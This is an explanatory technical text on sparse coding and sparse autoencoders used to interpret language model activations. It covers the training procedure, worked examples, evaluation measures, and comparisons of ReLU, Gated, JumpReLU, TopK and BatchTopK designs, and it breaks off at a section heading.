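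The result holds for every dictionary, not only for rotated ones. An input of strength s has length s, so by the triangle inequality, the non-negative coefficients that reconstruct it from directions of length 1 must add up to at least s. They add up to exactly s only if every active direction points the same way as the input. A dictionary can therefore reach the lowest L1 on all the data only if it contains d₁, d₂ and d₃. With three latents it contains nothing else, so the solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. If some reconstruction error is allowed and λ is smaller than the strengths, the best code still uses the same directions, with slightly lower coefficients.

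The latents have to be non-negative because d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃. If they could be negative, the sparsest code for an input with the first two features active would set the third latent to −1, even though the third feature is not active. The non-negative code with the lowest L1 norm is (1, 1, 0), which describes the input correctly.

This success depends on how the features occur. If two perpendicular features always appear together, each at strength 1, representing them with two latents gives a total L1 of 2. A single latent along their combined direction gives an L1 of only about 1.41, the length of their sum. Minimizing L1 would therefore favor a latent that represents the combination and neither feature alone.

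### Replacing the search with an encoder

A practical drawback of sparse coding is that it solves an optimisation problem for every input, both during training and afterwards. In *Efficient sparse coding algorithms*, Lee, Battle and colleagues (2006) called finding sparse codes a very difficult computational problem and proposed faster algorithms that alternate between two convex problems. A sparse autoencoder avoids this per-input optimisation by training one encoder on all the data. The encoder then computes an approximate code for any new input in a single pass.

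The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), a common way to solve the L1 problem, shows what the encoder leaves out. *Towards understanding residual and dilated dense neural networks* gives its update rule, which for non-negative codes becomes

z ← ReLU(z + (Dᵀx − DᵀDz − λ)/L)

where D is the matrix of dictionary directions and L is a constant that limits the size of each step. The term Dᵀx contains the dot product of the input with every direction. The term DᵀDz subtracts what the active units already account for, including their overlap with other directions. If the code starts at zero, the first step is

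z = ReLU((Dᵀx − λ)/L)

This is a weighted sum, a bias and a ReLU, the same form as the encoder Templeton and colleagues used. A one-pass encoder can learn better weights than these, but it has no later steps to correct for overlap.

With the three directions, this matters when two features are active at once. If only one is active, a ReLU gives the correct code, as the first section showed. If the first two are active at strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the ReLU gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), half the correct strengths. No other choice of weights and bias fixes this. For the first latent to equal 1 on d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃, its weights would have to be perpendicular to both d₂ and d₃, and the previous section showed that no nonzero weights are. Sparse coding with the correct dictionary gives the right code in all these cases. Researchers have since measured this disadvantage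 in autoencoders trained on larger networks.

### Early sparse autoencoders

Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, Christopher Poultney and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model* (2006). For each training input, their method searched for a code z that reconstructed the input well and stayed close to the encoder's output:

‖x − decoder(z)‖² + α‖z − encoder(x)‖²

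The method then adjusted the decoder to reconstruct the input from this code and the encoder to predict the code. After training, the encoder could produce the code alone. A nonlinear function between the code and the decoder compared each unit's value with its recent values, so that a unit could be strongly active only rarely. *Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks* (Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun, 2007) used an explicit sparsity penalty instead, and its encoder and decoder shared the same weights.

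Ng's notes describe a version with no search at all, trained by ordinary backpropagation. Its hidden units use the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Let ρ̂ⱼ be the average activation of unit j over the training set, and let ρ be a low target, such as 0.05. The training cost includes the penalty

β Σⱼ [ρ log(ρ/ρ̂ⱼ) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ⱼ))]

where β sets its weight. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the average equals the target. With a target of 0.05 and natural logarithms, it is about 0.09 for an average of 0.2 and 0.49 for an average of 0.5. Ng trained 100 hidden units on image patches of 10 × 10 pixels, and they learned to detect edges at different positions and orientations, much like the basis functions of Olshausen and Field.

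This penalty controls each unit's average activity across the data rather than the number of units active on one input. A unit that takes the value 0.05 on every input meets the target exactly without ever being zero. The L1 penalty acts on each input separately and, with a ReLU, produces exact zeros.

Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey set the number of active units directly in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Their encoder computes a weighted sum for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. L0 is therefore at most k on every input, with no penalty to tune and no shrinking of the surviving values. On images of handwritten digits, a larger k gave latents for small local strokes, while k = 10 gave latents that looked more like whole digits. So k affects what the latents represent as well as how accurate the reconstruction is. The TopK autoencoders now trained on language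 models descend from this design.

Makhzani and Frey also linked their rule to mutual coherence. Suppose that k features are active and the encoder uses the true directions as its weights. Overlap can lower an active feature's reading by at most (k − 1)μ times the greatest strength, and it can raise an inactive feature's reading to at most kμ times that strength. The k largest readings therefore belong to the right latents whenever (2k − 1)μ times the greatest strength is less than the smallest strength. If all the strengths are equal, this gives the same limit as before, which is five active features for μ = 0.1. If the strongest feature is twice as strong as the weakest, the limit falls to two. A single pass can therefore miss weak features that occur alongside strong ones.

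### From images to learned representations

In all these image experiments, the code described the pixels. Researchers later applied the same methods to vectors that another model had learned, so the code described how that model represented its input.

The first work of this kind used word vectors. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Manaal Faruqui, Yulia Tsvetkov and colleagues used an L1 penalty to turn existing word vectors into longer codes made up mostly of zeros. They then showed people several words that scored highly on one dimension and one word that did not, and asked them to pick the odd one out. People were right more often with the sparse codes than with the original vectors, which suggests that the words grouped by a sparse dimension had more in common.

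Sanjeev Arora, Yuanzhi Li and colleagues used sparse coding to separate the meanings of ambiguous words in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2018). They approximated each 300-dimensional word vector as a weighted sum of at most five directions from a shared set of about 2,000. The directions for "tie" included ones related to clothing and to sports results. They also created artificial ambiguous words by treating two unrelated words in the training text as one, and found that the new word's vector was close to a weighted sum of the two original vectors. Because they knew the true components, this test supports the assumption that a learned vector can be a sum of directions for separate meanings.

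In the same year, Anant Subramanian, Danish Pruthi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors in *SPINE*, using an encoder to compute each code instead of searching for it. Valentin Trifonov, Octavian-Eugen Ganea and colleagues extended sparse codes to sentence vectors in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018). They scored each dimension automatically by measuring how closely related its activating sentences were. Sparse vectors scored higher than dense ones on film dialogue and scene descriptions.

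These methods gave each word or sentence one fixed vector. A transformer's activation vectors also depend on the surrounding text and change from layer to layer. Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied sparse coding to these vectors in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). They learned one dictionary for all the layers of the language model BERT, with non-negative coefficients. In the early layers, many directions each corresponded to one sense of a word, such as "left" as a form of "leave". In later layers, they found directions for sentence patterns and for structures spanning longer passages. They still solved a separate optimisation problem for every activation vector.

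## Training a sparse autoencoder on a network's activations

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a network that has already been trained. They freeze the network's weights, run the network on a large amount of text, and record its activation vectors. They then train the autoencoder only on these vectors, without the text, labels or the network's predictions.

Three works established this procedure for language models. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022) tested it mainly on artificial data with known directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied it to two small language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a single layer of 512 neurons in much more detail.

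Bricken and colleagues first hoped to avoid using an autoencoder by training networks with sparse neurons from the start. They gave this up because a language model's training can reward polysemantic neurons even when there is no superposition. A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that text comes in four equally common kinds, each followed by its own token, and that the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron turns on for only one kind, the model predicts that kind perfectly and splits its probability equally among three tokens the rest of the time, so its loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and turns on for two kinds, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, which gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. An autoencoder trained afterwards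 minimises squared error instead, which does not create this problem.

### Collecting activation vectors

The researcher first chooses a layer and a site within it, such as the residual stream or the hidden neurons of the MLP. Cunningham and colleagues worked mostly on the residual stream, and Bricken and colleagues on MLP neurons just after the ReLU. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* uses the residual stream of two language models, three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through GPT-4. A layer near the end should contain many features without yet specialising in predicting the next token.

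The frozen network then processes text and produces one activation vector per token at the chosen site. Bricken and colleagues ran their network on 40 million passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and kept the vectors for 250 tokens from each. This gave them 10 billion vectors of 512 numbers each, which would take up about 10 terabytes at two bytes per number.

Each training step adjusts the weights using a batch of vectors. Vectors from the same passage tend to resemble each other, so the researcher shuffles them before training to make every batch draw on many passages. Bricken and colleagues trained for a million steps with batches of 8,192, or a little over 8 billion vectors. They never used a vector twice, which they found important, and they judged that more data made the latents sharper and easier to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues used only 5 to 50 million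 vectors, made one to three passes over them, and finished in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

Many researchers also normalise the vectors, because the balance between accuracy and sparsity depends on scale. If every activation vector doubles in length, the latents double too. This quadruples the squared error but only doubles the L1 penalty, so the same penalty setting has half as much influence. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* subtracts from each vector the average of its own coordinates and then rescales it to length 1. This puts every vector on the same scale but discards its original length.

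### The equations

The standard autoencoder, in the form that Bricken and colleagues used, computes a code z and a reconstruction x̂ from an activation vector x:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts both weight matrices and both biases to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

Each row of W_enc holds the weights that detect one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that this latent adds to the reconstruction. The columns of W_dec form the dictionary. For 4,096 latents and 512 neurons, the two matrices contain about 4.2 million weights.

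The decoder bias b_dec represents a typical activation vector. The encoder subtracts it and the decoder adds it back, so the latents only have to describe how a vector differs from it. Without b_dec, some latents would have to be active on almost every input to supply the average. This matters especially after a ReLU, where no activation is negative and the average is therefore well above zero. Bricken and colleagues initialize b_dec to the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors.

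The encoder bias b_enc acts as a threshold. If a latent's feature is absent but its direction overlaps with those of active features, the latent might still give a reading of 0.2. Scaling the encoder weights by 1.25 and setting the bias to −0.25 reduces this reading to 0 and leaves a reading of 1 unchanged.

The last term is the L1 penalty, written without absolute values because the ReLU makes every latent zero or positive. At λ = 0, nothing discourages a dense code, and at a very high λ every latent stays at zero. Later designs use different rules for activating latents to avoid the shrinkage that the penalty causes.

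All three teams trained with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning methods but preferred the autoencoder because it can handle billions of vectors and its encoder is about as powerful as a layer of the network being studied. A stronger method might recover from the activation vectors features that the network itself cannot extract.

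Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder's weights to the decoder's, using the same direction to detect a feature and to represent it, which halves the memory required. They found that this did no harm on the residual stream but sometimes did on MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues kept the two sets of weights separate. When several of their latents had similar decoder directions, the corresponding encoder weights were less similar, which made the latents easier to tell apart. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors rescaled to length 1.

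### Why the decoder directions have a fixed length

The loss as written can be lowered without making the latents sparser, the same problem that led Olshausen and Field to rescale their basis functions. A latent contributes zᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction, where dᵢ is its decoder direction. If we make dᵢ ten times longer and divide the latent's encoder weights and bias by ten, zᵢ falls to a tenth of its value. The contribution and the reconstruction error stay the same, but the latent's L1 penalty also falls to a tenth. Repeatedly rescaling every latent this way makes the total penalty as small as we like while the same latents stay active.

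The three teams closed the loophole by giving every decoder direction a length of exactly 1. Another solution leaves the lengths free but includes them in the penalty:

λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + z₃‖d₃‖ + …)

Making dᵢ ten times longer and zᵢ ten times smaller does not change their product, so rescaling no longer lowers the loss.

The simplest way to fix the length of each direction is to rescale it to 1 after every training step. But part of each proposed change to a direction only makes it longer or shorter, and rescaling cancels that part. Adam bases its later steps on a running record of earlier proposed changes, which still includes the cancelled part. Bricken and colleagues removed that part before each step, which reduced the total loss by a small but real amount.

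### A forward pass by hand

We can use the three directions in the plane to follow an activation vector through the whole autoencoder. Suppose the decoder contains the correct dictionary, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder is the transpose of the decoder, so each reading is the dot product of the activation vector with one of these directions. Both biases are zero.

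An input with only the first feature active, at strength 2, is x = (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving the code (2, 0, 0). The decoder then returns 2d₁ = (2, 0), the original input. The table repeats the calculation for two inputs with two active features.

| Input | x | Readings | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error |
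|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₁ | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| d₁ + d₂ | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |
| 2d₁ + 0.5d₂ | (1.75, 0.43) | 1.75, −0.5, −1.25 | (1.75, 0, 0) | (1.75, 0) | 0.19 |

The second row is the case from the previous section, in which interference halves the strength of both features.

The failure is worse in the third row, where the weaker feature disappears from the code even though the dictionary contains exactly the right direction for it. The second latent's reading is the second feature's strength minus half the first feature's strength, 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero.

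Directions in a real layer can overlap much less because there are many more dimensions. With a dot product of −0.05 instead of −0.5, two features of strength 1 would each be read as 0.95. But many features may be active on the same token, and their small effects on each reading can add up.

### Measuring the result

Researchers usually report three measurements, preferably on text that they did not use for training. The first is L0, averaged over tokens. The fraction of variance explained compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average activation vector x̄:

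1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²)/(sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0.

For example, suppose the data consist of six equally common inputs: the three directions on their own and the three sums of two directions, all at strength 1. The single directions have an L0 of 1 and no error, and the sums have an L0 of 2 and an error of 0.25. The average L0 is 1.5 and the average error is 0.125. All six vectors have length 1 and their average is zero, so the total variance is 1 and the autoencoder explains 87.5% of it.

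This measure gives the most weight to the directions with the largest variation, which are not necessarily the ones that later layers rely on. The third measurement is the rise in the language model's loss on text when each activation vector at the chosen site is replaced with its reconstruction and the remaining layers run as usual. A larger rise means that the missing information matters more for the model's predictions.

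When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. A model with a perplexity of 40 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by ln(40/25), or about 0.47. The reconstructions therefore lost a substantial amount of information, especially considering that the test replaced the activations of only one layer.

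Bricken and colleagues expressed the change as a share of what the layer contributes:

(loss without the layer − loss with the reconstruction)/(loss without the layer − original loss)

Bricken and colleagues' main autoencoder, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79%. One with 131,072 latents and a weak penalty recovered 94.5%. They regard such percentages as overestimates, because removing the whole MLP damages the model so badly that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. In informal tests, they reached similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP.

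Someone still has to choose λ, and a choice that lowers L0 generally makes the reconstruction worse. Cunningham and colleagues plotted this trade-off for many values of λ and found a curve with no sharp bend. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break the activation vectors into sparse parts, although confirming this would take many more experiments.

None of the three measurements tests whether the latents match features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar quality scores for autoencoders trained on randomly initialized transformers and on trained ones. Bricken and colleagues tried to guide their work with a single number, the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but it did not generally agree with their judgement of how interpretable the latents were. They relied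 instead on a mix of inspection, reconstruction error, how often each latent was active, and tests on toy data.

### Recovering known directions

Toy data allow a direct check because the experimenter knows the true directions. Sharkey and colleagues drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. They built each artificial activation vector by summing some of these directions, five on average, with strengths between 0 and 1, and made some directions more common than others. They then trained an autoencoder with 512 latents on the vectors alone.

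The score is the average, across the true directions, of each one's highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction. A score of 1 means the dictionary contains every true direction. The order of the latents doesn't affect the score, and extra latents don't lower it, so a dictionary with several copies of the same direction can still get a perfect score.

With λ between roughly 0.03 and 0.3, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely. Dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as true directions also worked. Sharkey and colleagues had thought the autoencoder might well find a different set of directions that reconstructed the data just as accurately. When λ was too low, it did learn a dictionary that had a small reconstruction error but did not match the true directions.

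*Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, whose title refers to the company where Sharkey and colleagues had worked, soon replicated the result. It mentions two further replications, one at Anthropic.

The artificial data made the task easier in some ways. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.06, so five active features interfere with each other much less than two do in two dimensions. Real features may also depend on each other. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes small networks whose autoencoders learned combinations of features instead of the true ones, whatever the learning rate or penalty. This mostly persisted even when 75% of the training inputs contained only one true feature. The result fits the earlier argument that an L1 penalty favours one latent for features that appear together.

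More recent tests use more realistic data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial data with up to hundreds of thousands of features. Some are correlated, some form hierarchies (such as animal, dog and poodle), and a few are very common while most are rare.

Sharkey and colleagues also tried their method on the MLP neurons of a language model with 31 million parameters, where the results were much less clear. They trained dictionaries of different sizes and expected those that had found the true directions to agree with each other, but the dictionaries often contained quite different directions. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* questions whether such agreement reliably shows that a dictionary has found the true directions. In the toy experiment, agreement seemed to be highest for a dictionary with only half as many latents as true directions,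 perhaps because a small dictionary learns the most common directions first.

The report gave a very tentative estimate of more than 100,000 features in this model, whose residual stream had 256 dimensions. Sharkey later regretted publishing a specific number because many people read too much into it. He strongly suspected the team had not trained the language-model autoencoders long enough. He also called it a mistake to divide the L1 penalty by the number of latents, because this weakened the penalty in larger dictionaries and made good settings harder to find.

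### Comparisons on Pythia

Cunningham and colleagues, whose project Sharkey supervised, obtained clearer results on language models. They studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have residual streams of 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Their dictionaries had half to eight times as many latents as dimensions.

They compared the latents with four other sets of directions: the coordinate axes (the neurons), random directions, principal components, and the directions found by independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for directions along which the distribution of the data is least like a bell curve. Sparse features should have this property, since they are usually zero and occasionally large. They tested 150 directions from each set in every layer. A language model wrote a short description of each direction, and the score was the correlation between the activity predicted from this description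 and the real activity.

On average, the latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth. They were about level with ICA in layer 4 of Pythia-70M and barely better than the alternatives in its last layer. The autoencoders may work less well in later layers. The scoring method may also be responsible, because latents in the last layers can often be explained best by their effect on the output, and the describing model was not given that information. ICA converged slowly, so the team ran it on only about 4 million residual-stream vectors, which put it at some disadvantage.

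The coordinate axes of the residual stream were no easier to interpret than random directions, as expected if the axes have no special role. On MLP neurons, the latents scored higher than the neurons, but many of the latents never became active.

Individual latents can lack a clear meaning even when the average score is better. In one dictionary, the first five latents (the order is arbitrary) scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The highest-scoring one was described as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. Latents in dictionaries smaller than the residual stream scored about as well as those in larger ones, so high scores are not evidence that the network stores more features than it has dimensions.

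Another experiment tested whether the latents isolate the information behind a particular prediction. Pythia-410M had to complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". For each sentence, the team made a copy with a different second name, such as Vanessa instead of Bob. They ran the model on the copy, recorded the latents in layer 11, and inserted some of these values while the model processed the original sentence. They measured how close its predictions were to those for the copy.

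Fewer latents than principal components had to be changed to reach the same closeness, and the total change to the activation vectors was smaller. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that the advantage came from sparsity. However, a stronger penalty left a larger gap that no number of latents could close, because the dictionary reconstructed less of the activation vector.

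### Latents and neurons in a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues chose a transformer with only one layer because it took little compute to study and probably had fewer features than a larger model. Researchers can also calculate directly which next tokens a latent makes more likely in such a model. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens and built dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for its 512 MLP neurons. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents.

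To compare latents with neurons, a member of the team rated a random sample of both without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by the inputs that activate them most. He proposed an interpretation for each and rated how specific it was, how well it fitted the activating text, and how well it fitted the tokens that became more likely. The team considered a total score above 8 out of 14 quite interpretable.

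The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. The difference is very large, but it comes from one rater, who was also an author, and 412 activation ranges across 162 latents and neurons.

Bricken and colleagues examined several latents more closely, including one that responds to Arabic script. This script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The latent does not respond to all Arabic script. For example, it is inactive on the prefix "al-" ("the"), where a different latent is active.

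They then tested whether the model uses this direction. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, and holding it at its highest observed value produced output that fitted the interpretation. The autoencoder was trained only on activation vectors, with no information about how they affect later predictions, so these results are separate evidence that the latent represents something the model uses and not just a pattern in the text.

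No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic the way the latent does. The neuron most correlated with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for only a small fraction of its activity. The latent's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons. In Nanda's replication on another one-layer model, 92% of the decoder directions were spread over more than ten neurons.

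Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start. The autoencoder for this model had a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the original Arabic latent, so the original was probably not an accident of one training run. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked such latents because these are easy to test. A simple rule can identify Arabic characters, but not text about fantasy games.

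Weak activations were harder to interpret than strong ones. When the Arabic latent was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were in Arabic script, compared with 98% when its activation was above 5. Human ratings showed the same pattern across other latents. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the latents' directions may be at a slight angle to those of the features. Each latent would then respond strongly to its own feature and weakly to others.

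## Rules for deciding which latents are active

The L1 penalty in the standard autoencoder also lowers the values of latents that should be active, an effect called shrinkage. In 2024, researchers proposed several other rules for choosing the active latents, which gave more accurate reconstructions at the same L0. Every rule still requires the researcher to choose, directly or indirectly, how many latents should be active, and a poor choice can lead the autoencoder to learn the wrong directions.

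### Shrinkage

Suppose an activation vector contains one feature of strength a, and the matching decoder direction has length 1. If the latent takes the value z, the loss is

(a − z)² + λz

The slope of this loss is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero when

z = a − λ/2

For a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the value that minimizes the loss is 0.9. The loss there is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, whereas the correct value of 1 gives a loss of 0.2. The penalty subtracts the same amount, λ/2, whatever the feature's strength, so weak features lose the largest share. (The earlier formula for sparse coding subtracted λ because it halved the squared error.) A feature of strength 0.2 loses half its value, and one of strength 0.1 disappears.

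*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a test for shrinkage in trained autoencoders. The researchers kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed, then searched for the latent strengths that gave the most accurate reconstruction. In ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, the search raised the strengths on average, as expected if the penalty had made them too small.

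One way to correct shrinkage is to train an autoencoder as usual and scale its latents back up afterwards. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by freezing a trained autoencoder and learning a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but improved reconstructions much less than their new design did. The result suggests that the L1 penalty also worsens the encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling can't repair.

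### Separating detection from strength

A latent's reading is the encoder's weighted sum plus its bias, before any activation rule. In a ReLU autoencoder, this number determines both whether the latent is active and how strong it is. The adjustment in the previous section removes a false reading of 0.2 and leaves a reading of 1 unchanged, but it also changes 0.6 to 0.5 and 2 to 2.25. A ReLU can't remove the false reading and also be accurate at every strength.

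The Gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculates two numbers for each latent, a gate g and a magnitude m:

g = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

m = ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The latent equals m if g is positive and 0 otherwise. The calculations of g and m use the same direction for each latent, with different scales and biases, to avoid doubling the size of the encoder.

The gate is difficult to train because it is a step function. A small change in g almost never switches a latent on or off, so the slope is zero and backpropagation can't tell which way to adjust the gate. The training loss therefore includes two terms that use the positive part of g directly:

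‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ ReLU(gᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

Here x̂_gate is a second reconstruction, made from ReLU(g) instead of the latents. The L1 penalty pushes the gates down, and the second reconstruction error pushes them up where they help describe the input. The penalty still shrinks g, but the latent takes its value from m. The second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its error does not affect the dictionary. Performance fell when the researchers let the error affect the dictionary.

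The second reconstruction increases the computation in each training step by up to 50%. Total training time usually rises by much less, because a large part of that time is spent producing or loading the activation vectors.

With shared directions, a Gated encoder is equivalent to a single encoder with a threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained this simpler form directly. Their activation function, JumpReLU, leaves a reading r unchanged if it is above a threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero:

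z = r if r > θ, otherwise 0

Each latent has its own positive threshold, which training adjusts. The loss penalises the number of active latents directly:

‖x − x̂‖² + λL0

In the example with a single feature, leaving the latent active adds λ to the loss, while switching it off adds a². The best threshold is therefore √λ. For λ = 0.04, the threshold is 0.2, so the autoencoder drops the feature when a is below 0.2 and represents it at full strength when a is above 0.2.

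A small change in θ has no effect on an input unless the latent's reading lies between the old and new thresholds. For almost any single input, the slope is therefore zero. The average loss over all the data does change, because some readings are always close to the threshold. Its derivative with respect to θ is

(G − λ)p(θ)

where p(θ) is the density of readings at the threshold, and G is the average rise in squared error from switching off a latent whose reading is exactly there. If G is less than λ, these borderline activations add more to the penalty than they save in error, so training raises the threshold. If G is greater than λ, training lowers it.

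In practice, the program estimates this derivative from readings within a narrow window around θ. This method, called a straight-through estimator, replaces a slope that is zero almost everywhere with a usable approximation. The penalty trains only the thresholds. The other weights are trained only on the reconstruction error, so the penalty does not push them to make active latents smaller.

JumpReLU needs only one reconstruction per training step, but someone has to choose the window width and the initial threshold. The setting λ controls L0 only indirectly, so reaching a particular L0 usually requires training several autoencoders. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe another version that penalises the squared difference from a target L0.

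### Fixing the number of active latents

The TopK rule of Makhzani and Frey, which keeps only the k largest readings, sets L0 directly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* applies it to language models:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

The main loss is just the squared error. Gradients pass unchanged through the k largest activations, and the others receive none for that input. A latent that never reaches the top k therefore stops learning unless the loss includes an extra term for inactive latents.

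The refitting test that detected shrinkage in ReLU autoencoders found no upward bias in TopK autoencoders. Refitting improved the ReLU reconstructions but closed only part of the gap to TopK, which agrees with the earlier evidence that the L1 penalty affects more than the strengths of the latents.

The main disadvantage is that every token gets the same number of active latents, regardless of how much its activation vector contains. The autoencoder also becomes specialised to the k used in training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that allowing slightly more active latents after training lowers the reconstruction error, but allowing many more raises it. Adding a second loss term, calculated with 4k active latents, solves this but makes reconstruction at k slightly worse.

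In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) make k the average number of active latents per token across a batch. Their rule keeps the n × k largest latent activations in a batch of n activation vectors, so individual tokens can have more or fewer than k active latents. In a trained BatchTopK autoencoder, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the tokens with few active latents were beginning-of-text markers, which carry little information.

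During training, a token's code depends on the other tokens in its batch. This would be inconvenient after training, so Bussmann and colleagues take the smallest retained activation in each of many batches and use the average as a fixed threshold. The finished autoencoder is a JumpReLU autoencoder whose latents all share one threshold.

The table applies the rules to the readings of three latents on two tokens. The L1 row assumes that the decoder directions are perpendicular and that each reading equals the feature's true strength.

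| Rule | Token A, readings 2.0, 0.3, 0.1 | Token B, readings 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty, λ = 0.2 | 1.9, 0.2, 0 | 1.4, 1.1, 0.8 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 2.0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 0.3, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 |

TopK keeps the k largest latent activations on each token, so it can keep an activation of 0.3 on token A while discarding one of 0.9 on token B. BatchTopK has the same average L0 but selects the largest activations across the whole batch, so it would keep the 0.9 before the 0.3.

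### Comparisons at equal L0

Allowing more active latents generally makes reconstruction easier, so researchers compare designs at the same L0. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated autoencoders, they gave the standard autoencoders 50% more latents to make up for the extra computation that Gated training needs. The Gated autoencoders still balanced accuracy and sparsity better at every site tested in the language models Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. At many sites, they preserved the model's predictions equally well with half as many active latents.

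Some of this advantage may come from the many weakly active latents in standard autoencoders, which raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. According to the Gated study, removing them after training might close part of the gap. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* supports this by showing that training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak penalty and then cutting off its smallest latents sometimes worked better than training with a stronger penalty.

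In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents at nine sites. At equal L0, replacing activation vectors with JumpReLU reconstructions raised the model's loss less than using Gated reconstructions, and about as much as using TopK reconstructions or slightly less. JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of each dictionary.

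On GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activation vectors more accurately than TopK and did less damage to the models' predictions. It also did better than JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, it had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at an L0 of 16, 32 and 64, but it did less damage to predictions only at 16. At 32 and 64, its more accurate reconstructions therefore lost more of the information that later layers use than JumpReLU's did.

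Human ratings showed no clear difference between the designs. Raters in the Gated study scored each latent 0 (uninterpretable), 1 (maybe) or 2 (interpretable). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average than standard ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. In the JumpReLU study, five raters gave similar scores to JumpReLU, TopK and Gated latents. Bussmann and colleagues did not collect human ratings.

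### Choosing the wrong L0

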